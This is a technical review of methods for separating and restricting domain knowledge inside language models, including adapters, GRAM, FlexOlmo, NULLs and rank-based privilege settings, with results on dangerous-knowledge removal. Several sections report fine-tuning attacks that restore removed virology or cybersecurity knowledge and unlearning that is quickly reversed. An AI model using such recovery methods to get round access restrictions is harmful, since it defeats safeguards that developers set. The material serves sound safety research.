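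One of the experiment's two scores is **execution accuracy**, the share of questions for which the model's query returns exactly the right result. Every correct query returns at least one row, so a query that returns nothing can't pass by accident. One wrong column name is usually enough to fail a question.

**Normalised tree edit distance** gives partial credit. A program arranges the model's conditions as a tree, counts the edits needed to turn it into the correct tree, and divides that count by the number of nodes in the correct tree. A perfect match scores 0. If the correct tree has 20 nodes and the model's version needs four edits, the distance is 0.2. Long and badly wrong conditions can score above 1.

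The table compares the combined adapters with the two jointly trained reference models described earlier. The separate averages for single-database and joint questions are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Model or rule | Edit distance, one database | Edit distance, joint | Edit distance, overall mean | Execution accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all databases and on combinations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98–100% |
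| Trained on all databases, no combinations | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0–1.7% |
| Logit composition | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Maximum Difference | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.55 | not reported |
| PEM Addition | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | not reported |
| LoraHub | 1.93 | 1.83 | 1.88 | not reported |

Logit composition comes closer to the correct queries than a single model trained on all three databases without examples that combine them. All of its advantage comes from the joint questions, possibly because the single model was trained on hundreds of thousands of queries that each stayed inside one database, and learned to do the same. In logit composition, the other database's adapter can still give the top score to a column from that database.

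Alabdulkareem and colleagues conclude that their method retains all of the baseline's performance. They argue that the fraction retained matters more than absolute accuracy, which depends on the size of the model. But a method could match the baseline on joint questions and still fail almost every time. They report execution accuracy only for the two reference models.

Logit composition's missing accuracy figure can be roughly estimated from its distance scores. For questions that ChatGPT had reworded, the paper reports both distance and accuracy for the reference models. On joint questions, their accuracy was 33% or 50% at a distance of 0.1, 21% or 29% at 0.2, about 3% at 0.3, and zero at 0.4. On the original questions, logit composition had distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 for the four combinations of databases. If the same relation holds, it answered perhaps a quarter of the questions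 correctly for its best pair and very few for the others. This is only a guess, because different models make different kinds of mistakes, but high accuracy seems unlikely at those distances.

The rewording also lowered the score of the upper reference, the model trained on combinations, from 98–100% to between 21% and 50% on joint questions, so much of its near-perfect score depended on familiar phrasing. Logit composition had a mean distance of 0.30 on the reworded questions, slightly worse than the 0.28 for the model trained without combinations. It did better only on the joint questions (about 0.28 against 0.35), although the paper's caption reports a win without that qualification.

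In another test, the column names were replaced with animal names so that the model couldn't guess a column from the English question. Logit composition then scored 0.36 and the jointly trained model 0.31. On the joint questions alone, the two scored nearly the same.

All three adapters were loaded for every question, even when it concerned only one or two databases. The results therefore describe a user with access to all three domains. They don't show how well the system would answer a user with access to only two, or how much that user could still get from the third.

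The comparison between the two reference models is the most informative. Accuracy on joint questions collapses even when the domains aren't separated, because the training data contains no examples that combine them, so separating the databases into adapters could hardly lower it further. Separation could lower accuracy more in a model that was good at combining what it had learned, but this experiment can't show how much.

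### How well unrestricted models combine facts

An ordinary model has all its domains in the same weights, so if it fails a question that needs two domains, access control isn't the reason. Three studies from 2026 measure how often ordinary models fail such questions, which gives a baseline for restricted models.

*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,598 multi-turn sessions across 20 scientific domains. Each session draws on one to four domains, and later questions build on earlier ones. The models answer without search tools. A session counts as a success if the share of correct answers passes a fixed threshold.

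For six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), the average success rate on questions with definite answers was 38.7% with one domain, 28.1% with two, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four. By this measure, almost all of the decline comes with the second domain, although Gong and colleagues describe a decline that speeds up as they add domains.

On other measures, scores drop less with the second domain and decline more steadily after it. The share of the reference answer's words found in the large models' answers was 28.8% for one domain, 25.8% for two and 18.2% for four. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, accuracy across the tested models fell from 37.1% for one domain to 33.0% for two.

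These figures probably overstate how hard it is to combine knowledge from different domains. The researchers didn't check that a model knew the facts each question required, and they found that questions became harder as the number of domains rose. The drop therefore reflects both missing knowledge and failure to combine it. They also chose domains that were close in meaning, so the results may not apply to a pair as different as pharmacology and billing.

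In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) count a joint question only if the model gives the right answer for each fact across several wordings and answers each sub-question correctly on its own. If it then gets the joint question wrong, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

The main test has 390 questions about the order of historical events, and each question needs between 2 and 11 facts. In a related test, one model had the dates of the discovery of penicillin and the end of the First World War, but when asked which came first, it replied that it had insufficient evidence.

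On two-fact questions, Qwen3-8B (an open model from Alibaba) made no errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%, although the three were almost equally reliable on the individual facts. All three models often failed when questions needed more facts. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the four-fact questions and 81% of the eight-fact ones. The samples are small, with only 17 to 25 two-fact questions per model.

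The failure rates are also upper limits, because the automatic grader often rejected answers that a human accepted. When Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures from two related tests, they attributed 28% to scoring or formatting problems.

In a smaller test that mixed scientific and historical facts, Qwen3 failed 21 of 100 questions. It had failed none of the 360 questions in an easy, purely historical set. Crossing domains might explain the difference, but the mixed set also had different kinds of tasks and some noisy facts.

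The figures above come from models that wrote at most a few sentences before answering, and longer reasoning made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3 reason at length first, it corrected 13 of 18 failures on four-fact questions and 7 of 10 on six-fact questions. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 57% to 29%. So the model had the facts and could often combine them when it wrote out the steps. Llama-2 could not write out steps in the MIT experiment on SQL composition.

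Training on questions that combine facts also helped. Qwen2.5 was trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers to questions with two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its reliability on individual facts barely changed. On eight-fact questions, which were not in the training, the failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%. A longer training run that included them lowered it to 36%.

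This might help with separated domains. If a developer trained the shared base model to combine public facts, it might then combine private ones better, without any adapter training on another domain's data. Nobody tested that here, and the weak transfer from four facts to eight is a reason for caution.

A joint question also puts two tasks into one prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured how much performance drops when a prompt combines unrelated tasks. They selected tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, then put several of them into one prompt. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when given ten science questions from GPQA-Diamond at once.

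Their explanation is that models reason less about each task when there are more of them. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens that a task gets in a prompt with k tasks, then in the open models they studied:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, which means that with three tasks in the prompt, each gets about 55% of the reasoning it would get alone, and with ten, about 29%. Every task loses roughly the same share, so the ones that need long reasoning fail first. Short factual questions were barely affected.

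Answering both parts of a two-part question together probably lowers a strong model's accuracy only slightly. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.7% on GPQA-Diamond when given questions in random groups of six, compared with 89.5% when given one at a time. Li and colleagues used only independent tasks from a single dataset, so they didn't measure how well models combine the answers.

The studies suggest that even an unrestricted model would answer some of the pharmacist's joint questions wrongly, though fewer if it reasons before it answers. A low score for combined adapters is therefore weak evidence against separation. The checks that Yu and colleagues use would help to find the cause. If the combined adapters can state both the dosing rule and the kidney results but can't say whether the dose is too high, they have the same problem as an ordinary model. If they can no longer state one of the two facts,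 interference between the adapters is the more likely cause.

### Putting both domains in the prompt

If the hospital used retrieval instead, a search program could paste both the dosing protocol and the kidney results into the prompt, and there would be no adapters to combine. The prompt could also hold documents that span domains, such as the discharge letter.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues object that retrieval requires a model that already understands the domain. This objection is weaker for their own experiment than they suggest. Each database had only two or three tables, so a description of every permitted database should fit into a short prompt. They didn't compare their adapters with a model given such a prompt.

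It is stronger for a subject such as pharmacology, and stronger still for joint questions. A search for "bed 12" and "gabapentin" may find the patient's record but miss a page about dosing in kidney disease, because that page looks relevant only to someone who knows that kidney function matters. The search may need two steps, with the first result determining what to look for next.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested retrieval of this kind without access control. Their system stores each fact as a separate entry with a subject, a relation and a value, such as a drug, a measurement and a number. A small language model turns the user's question into a subject and relation, the database looks up the matching entry, and a larger model writes the answer from it.

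The cross-domain test used 90 stored facts from pharmacology, materials science and clinical trial design, and 15 questions that connected these subjects, such as how a compound's binding properties might affect the choice of material to deliver it. A separate language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for specificity, traceability to source data and practical usefulness. The average score was 4.6 with retrieval and 3.0 without it.

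These scores are weak evidence that retrieval helps combine domains. The comparison model had none of the 90 facts, although a summary table in the paper labels it "In-Context", as if the facts had been in its prompt. The largest gain, from 2.2 to 4.8, was in tracing claims to source data, which a model that never received the data could hardly do. The other two scores rose less, from 3.4 to 4.9 for specificity and from 3.4 to 4.1 for usefulness. No version of the test supplied facts from only one domain, so the scores don't show whether the good answers needed both. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the test used 15 open-ended questions and no human judges.

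Another of their tests has definite answers, but it stays within pharmacology. Each of the 19 questions required two facts from a collection of 500. For example, the model had to find the drug that blocks two given proteins and then look up its strength. With all 500 facts in the prompt, the model got 6 questions right. With retrieval of the relevant facts, it got 15 right and missed the other 4 because the system didn't split the question into the right two lookups.

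On questions that needed a single fact, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at least 99% accurate with up to 7,000 facts in the prompt, so size alone doesn't explain the low score when everything is included. The difficulty seems to lie in using one fact to find another, which favours a system that searches each permitted domain separately and passes on only what the question needs.

Even when retrieval finds the right facts, the model still has to combine them. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall anything. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but still got the main question wrong in 28 of those 36 (78%). That figure is based on the paper's results for each type of task, although the paper itself states 88.9%. Qwen2.5 was a small model without extended reasoning, so a current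 model would probably do much better.

None of these results shows whether the pharmacist would do better with two adapters or with two documents in the prompt. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested combined adapters on SQL with a 2023 model, while Zahn and Chana tested retrieval on different questions with much newer models. The tests by Jayaraman and colleagues and by Roland and colleagues don't answer this either, because neither includes joint questions.

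## Modules reserved for each domain during pretraining

Developers add adapters after pretraining, and pretraining does not prepare the model for several adapters at once. A developer can instead reserve some weights for each domain before pretraining and train everything in a single run. The hospital's model would then have a large shared part that every user gets and three small modules, for pharmacology, patient records and billing. When the clerk asks a question, the system would switch off the patient records module.

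Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tried an early version of this approach, called DEMix, in 2021. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has an attention part that moves information between words and a feedforward block that processes each word separately. The feedforward blocks seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. DEMix gives each domain its own feedforward block, called an expert, in every layer. Text from a domain passes only through that domain's experts, and removing those experts approximates a model that never trained on the domain.

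The experts share no feedforward block, so an expert for a small domain has to learn ordinary English from that domain's texts alone. Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model on children's stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own experts. Its compute ratio, where 1.0 would match a model trained on everything, was 0.25 on the other topics and 0.18 on those four.

### Choosing which weights learn from a text

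Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the prediction error. Ordinarily every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of the gradients depending on what the text is about. In one layer the change looks like this:

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here a is the layer's normal output, and m is a mask of ones and zeros that the developer chooses for each kind of text. The function stop() passes a value forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction, only which weights the text updates.

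In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on texts about dangerous biology by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary educational web pages by 1.94, so the deletion harmed the model's general performance too.

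A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary pages. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the deleted neurons had held information about more than those tokens.

Repairing a model after removing a subject is practical for a developer who removes it permanently, but not for a hospital that switches modules on and off between requests. The hospital's model has to work properly with every combination of modules from the start.

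### GRAM, step by step

Roland and colleagues call their 2026 method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core block that is always on, and one much smaller module per restricted domain. The layer computes:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If the hospital orders its modules as pharmacology, patient records and billing, the pharmacist's profile is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the clerk's is (1, 1, 0, 1).

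During training, each batch comes from one dataset, and its label determines what happens:

- **General text.** The core processes the batch and learns from it. With a probability called *core robustness*, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns from the batch too.
- **Text from a restricted domain.** The core and that domain's module process the batch together, and the module always learns from it. The core and the other shared weights, such as those for attention, learn from it only with a probability called *auxiliary spread*.

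All other modules stay off during the batch, so they neither contribute to the prediction nor change. A third setting, the *auxiliary factor*, controls how often training draws on each restricted domain. At a factor of 3, the model trains on three times each domain's natural share of the data and correspondingly less general text.

Core robustness addresses the damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. Without it, the modules never train on general text, and in tests on children's stories the compute ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. With core robustness between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1.0, the core came to depend on having some module on, and its ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

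Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved quality but weakened separation. The ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on permitted topics, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on switched-off topics.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiments, however, Roland and colleagues froze them for only about half of such batches. In the experiment on stories, they froze them for about 70%.

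The shared weights therefore learn from some restricted texts, so GRAM lacks the guarantee that separate adapters give. Setting auxiliary spread to zero wouldn't fully restore that guarantee. The core would still train on some general batches alongside the patient-records module, so the core's weights would depend indirectly on what that module had learned. No proof establishes how well GRAM separates domains, so the separation has to be measured.

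Setting a module's m to 0 switches it off without further training. Values between 0 and 1 also work. As Roland and colleagues raised the weight on the virology module from 0 to 1, the ratio on virology climbed steadily to about 0.98 while the ratio on general text stayed flat. But for patient records, it's hard to say what partial access would mean.

### How the compute ratio works

A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because improvements get harder as training goes on. The compute ratio converts it into a share of training. First, Roland and colleagues train a reference model, an ordinary transformer, on all the data and measure its loss on each domain about 100 times along the way. For each domain they fit a curve to these measurements:

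L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

L is the loss after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Solving for s gives the number of steps that the reference model needed to reach any given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the tested model's loss, divided by the same number for the reference model's final loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that for virology A is 8, α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, and that the reference model trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.97. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.20. The reference model reached that loss after (8/3.20)¹⁰ ≈ 9,540 steps, so the ratio is 9,540/20,000, or about 0.48. With the module on, the GRAM model's loss is 2.99, which the reference model reached after about 18,800 steps, so the ratio is 0.94.

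In this example, an increase in loss from 2.97 to 2.99 lowers the ratio by 0.06, so ratios just below 1 can reflect very small differences in prediction. The fitted curve has no minimum loss. A model that beats the reference gets a ratio above 1, which estimates how much longer the reference would have had to train to match it.

### Results with at most one module on

The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters. Four of the 48 topics had modules. The experiment compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on the other 44 topics alone and four on those plus one of the reserved topics. On permitted topics, the average ratio was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering. On removed topics, it was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, so the close match on stories about deadlines was typical.

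Restricting some topics had little effect. A filtered model trained without any stories set in the past still reached 0.90 on them, according to the detailed figures on Roland and colleagues' project page. GRAM with that module off also reached 0.90. Presumably stories set in the past share most of their language and plot with other stories, so restricting this topic achieves very little by any method.

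The sample texts show what a model writes when it lacks knowledge of a topic. The researchers gave each model the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when its aliens module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

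The number of modules had little effect. Roland and colleagues raised it from 4 to 20 while dividing a fixed amount of text among the modules. Ratios on general and permitted stories stayed around 0.9, while ratios on switched-off topics rose a little but remained between about 0.65 and 0.74.

The second, more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp is rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. The general data included papers from other fields in the same format as the restricted papers, so that a low virology score would reflect missing knowledge rather than unfamiliar formatting.

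The comparison methods were filtering, LoRA adapters on a base model that had trained only on general data, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on restricted text as uncertain as possible. These are average compute ratios over five profiles, one with no restricted domain and four with one each. The last column is the ratio on removed domains after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from each:

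| Method | General text | Permitted domain | Removed domains | Removed domains after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM and LoRA removed domains about as well as filtering, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most, but the attack restored nearly all of the removed knowledge. LoRA resisted the attack slightly better than GRAM, and its base model was never trained on restricted text. If each of the hospital's users needed only one domain, the hospital would have little reason, based on these results, to choose GRAM over LoRA adapters.

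The averages for removed domains combine very different results. With only the virology module switched on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The general data contained no Lisp, but it included web pages, ordinary code and computer science papers that probably contain much of the same information as the cybersecurity data.

The 0.82 for filtering looks like a collateral loss, since each filtered model was trained without at least three domains and did worse on the one that was kept. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's higher score to transfer between domains. They may be right, but two details of the training make this comparison poor evidence for transfer.

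First, GRAM sampled the restricted domains at three or four times their natural share. In the stories experiment, where it used the natural share, it had no advantage over filtering. Second, the reference model mixed several datasets in each weight update, while the other models at this size used a single dataset per update. When the researchers trained the reference architecture on one dataset per update at 200 million parameters, its ratio on the four domains fell from 1.00 to 0.76, although it had trained on all of them. This was a single run, and they expect a smaller effect at 800 million parameters. At 5 billion parameters, where every model mixed its datasets, filtering scored 1.01 on virology and the apparent collateral loss disappeared.

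### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. They report results for the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three domains. At 50 million parameters, the average ratio on the removed domains was 0.70 for GRAM and 0.67 for filtering. At 5 billion, both were 0.42. They attribute the drop to larger models learning more domain-specific knowledge, which they can't get from text in other domains, whereas small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text.

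The ratio compares each model with a reference of the same size, so the trend is relative. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the domains they are supposed to lack. Absolute performance is the relevant measure for anyone worried about what a user can do with a restricted model.

Larger models also resisted the fine-tuning attack better, with the ratio after the attack falling from 1.09 at 50 million parameters to 0.45 at 5 billion. Part of this improvement comes from giving the attacker the same half a million tokens at every size, which is about 22% of the smallest model's training data on each domain but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with more text would recover more, even from a filtered model.

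GRAM's ratio on virology rose from 1.02 at 2 billion parameters to 1.51 at 5 billion, which Roland and colleagues call an anomaly. At 5 billion, they had switched to mixed updates but kept the high auxiliary factor that had compensated for the previous kind of update. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

### All four modules at once

The pharmacist needs two modules on, and GRAM never had more than one on during this training. Roland and colleagues tested what happens with all four, using the 800-million-parameter model, and did the same with the four LoRA adapters by adding their outputs:

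| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 (off) | 0.95 | 0.72 (off) | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 (off) | 0.96 | 0.60 (off) | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 (off) | 0.84 | 0.10 (off) | 0.84 |

GRAM's virology ratio fell by about 0.04, which is within the margin of error, while LoRA's fell by 0.17. Across all four domains, GRAM averaged 0.97 when each module was on alone and 0.93 when all were on, and LoRA's average fell from 0.98 to 0.81. Roland and colleagues say the LoRA adapters get worse in every category. But with all modules on, GRAM has no advantage on Lisp, and its ratio on general text also falls slightly.

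This is the most encouraging result so far for users with several domains, because it suggests that interference between separately stored domains is avoidable. It also means one run could serve all 16 profiles. The published results cover six of them: no module, each module alone, and all four. They don't include any profile with two or three modules, such as the pharmacist's, though it would be surprising if those did much worse than the profile with all four.

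Roland and colleagues say they can't yet explain why GRAM's modules combine better. The type of module may not be the reason. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, they built GRAM with LoRA-style modules and fine-tuned GRAM-style modules onto a finished base model. The results depended far more on the training procedure than on the type of module. But they don't report scores for combined modules in that test.

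Core robustness is a plausible cause. It trains the shared weights to work with whichever module is on, whereas LoRA's base model is frozen before any adapter is added. Repeating the test with all modules on and core robustness set to zero would help show whether it is the cause.

A ratio of 0.95 on virology with every module on shows only that the other modules don't interfere. The tests had no joint questions, so they don't show whether the model can use virology and nuclear physics together. The models would also have been hard to question because they had no instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

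The modules may handle joint questions better than averaging the final predictions of two adapters does. They add their outputs inside every layer, so later layers can use what both have contributed. But these experiments never turned on two modules for the same training text, and they gave each text only one label, so a discharge letter that spans two domains is no easier to label than it is with adapters. A GRAM model trained on texts sorted into single domains could fail at joint questions, just as the SQL model trained without combined examples did.

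### When half the labels are missing

Sorting a pretraining dataset by domain is never perfect. To test how much this matters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general. For GRAM, they switched on the core and all four modules for each unlabelled batch and updated them all.

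With every restricted domain removed, GRAM's average ratio on those domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA. After the fine-tuning attack, GRAM's ratio was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for filtering and 0.86 for LoRA. GRAM did slightly worse on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99).

Filtering fails here for a simple reason. Half the virology papers have no label, so the filtered model trains on them. (The developer could throw out all unlabelled text instead, but that would mean losing half the data.) GRAM trains on the same papers, and Roland and colleagues think it does better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption:

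1. Labelled virology papers train the virology module until it predicts such text well.
2. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, the module is on and already makes good predictions, so little error remains.
3. With little error, the gradients are small, and the core has less reason to learn the same material. What the model does learn tends to build on what the module already knows.

A failure of DEMix fits this account. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a small model when only some of those stories were labelled. In DEMix, an unlabelled forest story passes only through the general expert, so the forest expert learns nothing from it. Switching from the forest expert to the general one improved predictions on forest stories, because the general expert had trained on far more text.

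Absorption could also remove too much. In another test, Cloud and colleagues reserved one dimension of a model's internal state for the word "California", and it also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. A module for patient records might similarly absorb general medical knowledge that the clerk is allowed to use.

The missing labels in this experiment were also random, which is an easier case than real filing errors. A patient letter misfiled under billing would still train the billing module, which the clerk can use.

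The rule for unlabelled text might still help with joint questions. The hospital could deliberately leave letters that span domains unlabelled, so that all the modules learn from them together. The core would learn from them too, which would make leakage more likely. Nobody seems to have tried this approach.

### Modules trained by separate owners

GRAM needs all the data in one place. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model whose parts come from organisations that never share their data. It would suit a group of hospitals that want a common model but can't pool their records. Training works like this:

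1. A developer trains a model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feedforward blocks. The originals and the attention layers stay frozen, and the owner trains only the duplicates, which become that owner's expert.
3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents what its data is about, starting from the average embedding of a sample of its documents.
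4. The developer puts all the experts into one model. For each token in each layer, a router compares the token's internal representation with every owner's list and uses the few experts that match best.

Every owner trains their expert with the same frozen public blocks, so each expert learns to work with those blocks and, indirectly, with the other experts. But no two private experts are trained together, so the router isn't trained to choose between them. Shi and colleagues compensate by lowering every private expert's score, so that the public expert handles a token unless a private one is clearly a better match.

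Removing an expert and its list removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, which GRAM can't guarantee. This guarantee is slightly weaker if the developer takes the optional step of tuning the whole router on public texts that owners picked for their similarity to their private ones. The remaining lists may then reflect a little of what a removed owner's data was like.

Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, with seven simulated private datasets that included news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone, and about 10% higher than models merged by earlier methods from separately trained ones. Although its parts were trained separately, it also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

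On some benchmarks, none of the private datasets helped on its own, but using several experts together clearly improved scores. Of the results on separately trained parts, this comes closest to showing that the parts can do something together that none can do alone. But the tasks are general benchmarks, with no check that a question needs two particular datasets. Combining several models also often improves scores simply because their errors partly cancel out, which could explain the gain.

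### A different set of neurons for every document

Both GRAM and FlexOlmo need a block of weights for each domain, which limits them to a modest number of domains. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, wanted to be able to remove any one of about six million Wikipedia articles. Their model, NULLs, has 500 feedforward neurons per layer that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each article uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles share on average only 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks.

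Unlike GRAM, NULLs blocks no gradients, so the shared neurons learn from every article. Ghosal and colleagues rely on competition between the shared neurons and each article's sinks to separate the knowledge. An article's sinks learn its particular facts first because they get few conflicting updates, while the shared neurons get them from millions of other articles. The shared neurons then have little error left to correct, and they gradually lose any trace of those facts. Facts that many articles repeat still accumulate in the shared neurons.

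The experiment tested a billion-parameter model on fill-in-the-blank questions. A fact counted as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average for several plausible wrong ones. Removing an article meant using the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model's knowledge of facts that also appear elsewhere barely changed, but it lost most facts found only in the removed article. Both results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article.

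Some facts from a single article survived in both models. Ghosal and colleagues call these inferred facts, because the retrained model had never seen the article and must have inferred them from general knowledge or related articles. Separating the weights better wouldn't remove these facts, which are a measured example of inference from permitted knowledge.

Removal also withstood a fine-tuning attack. In a separate test, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models on part of the Harry Potter books and measured how fast they relearned the rest. NULLs with the books' sinks turned off relearned it about as fast as a model that had not been trained on the books, while fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method.

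NULLs was designed for removing sources, so using it for access control would require a careful definition of a source. If every letter in a patient's file is a separate source and ten letters mention the same diagnosis, that repetition would tend to put the diagnosis in the shared neurons, which the clerk uses. Treating all patient records as one source should avoid this, but the hospital has to decide before training, because NULLs can only remove sources that the developer defined at the start.

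Joint questions are also difficult because each training document switches on the sinks of only one source. Ghosal and colleagues' tests also use one source at a time. To apply the trial-drug protocol to the patient in bed 12, the model would need the sinks for both the protocol and the patient's file switched on together, a combination that never occurred in training. The system would also have to identify the two sources before answering.

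## Lowering a user's privileges inside one set of weights

GRAM and NULLs require developers to define the domains before pretraining. Vanagas and colleagues start from a finished model, whose domains are already mixed in the same weights. They look for parts of the computation that a restricted domain needs more than other subjects do, and the system turns those parts down for users without permission. The stored weights are the same for everyone, so a user who gains a permission gets the full computation back at once.

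### Turning down parts of a model

The mechanism comes from Rauba and colleagues, who rewrite a large weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, B and A. In LoRA, such a product is a small addition to W, but here it replaces W:

W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r

Each b is a column of B, each a is a row of A, and the rank r is the number of terms the system uses. At the maximum rank, the sum is close to the original matrix. Lowering the rank drops terms from the end of the sum, which narrows the range of outputs the layer can produce.

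Cutting the ranks of an ordinary model severely damages its performance. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the two factors, at each step reducing the prediction error at both the full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank. In their tests on matching brackets, the model failed on hard problems first as the rank fell. A single rank for the whole model would therefore limit how hard a problem the model can solve more than which subjects it can handle.

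Lowering only some parts of the model restricted its knowledge more selectively. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowering most parts individually made little difference, but lowering a few affected particular school subjects. Some combinations suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology, with no reported loss elsewhere.

Vanagas and colleagues give every feedforward matrix its own control. The open model Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with three such matrices each, so it has 84 controls (the paper's "control coordinates"). Each control can be set to one of ten ranks ("privilege levels"), which makes 10⁸⁴ possible combinations. Useful restrictions lower only a few controls, so the fine-tuning alternates between lowering all 84 together and lowering one to three at random.

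To suppress a domain, they search for a setting as follows:

1. A single pass forward and back through the model estimates how much each level of each control would weaken its preference for the right answers.
2. They lower the promising controls one at a time and measure the real change in accuracy.
3. A search combines controls. It rewards lower accuracy on the restricted domain and penalises lost accuracy on other subjects.
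4. They reject any setting that raises perplexity on ordinary text by more than 10%.
5. They test the chosen setting once, on held-out questions that the search never used.

The estimates in the first step mattered little. When the search for a chemistry setting started from randomly chosen controls, it achieved 71% as much suppression but needed 2.8 times as many evaluations. Even the controls that looked least suitable lowered chemistry accuracy by 7.4 points. These figures come from the questions used in the search, but they suggest that chemistry knowledge is spread widely through the model.

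### Two users and three domains

Suppose the hospital has one setting that suppresses billing, for the pharmacist, and another that suppresses patient records, for the clerk. With three controls and invented levels out of ten, the two users might look like this:

| | Pharmacology | Patient records | Billing | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | yes | yes | no | 10 | 6 | 4 |
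| Clerk | yes | no | yes | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Meet | yes | no | no | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Join | yes | yes | yes | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The meet takes the lower level of each control, and the join takes the higher. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two members have a meet and a join.

A medical student who may use only pharmacology is under both restrictions, so the hospital can give her the meet of the two settings without another search. But the meet turns down more of the model's computation than either setting the hospital has tested, so the model may no longer answer pharmacology questions well. Vanagas and colleagues therefore test the model's utility at meets.

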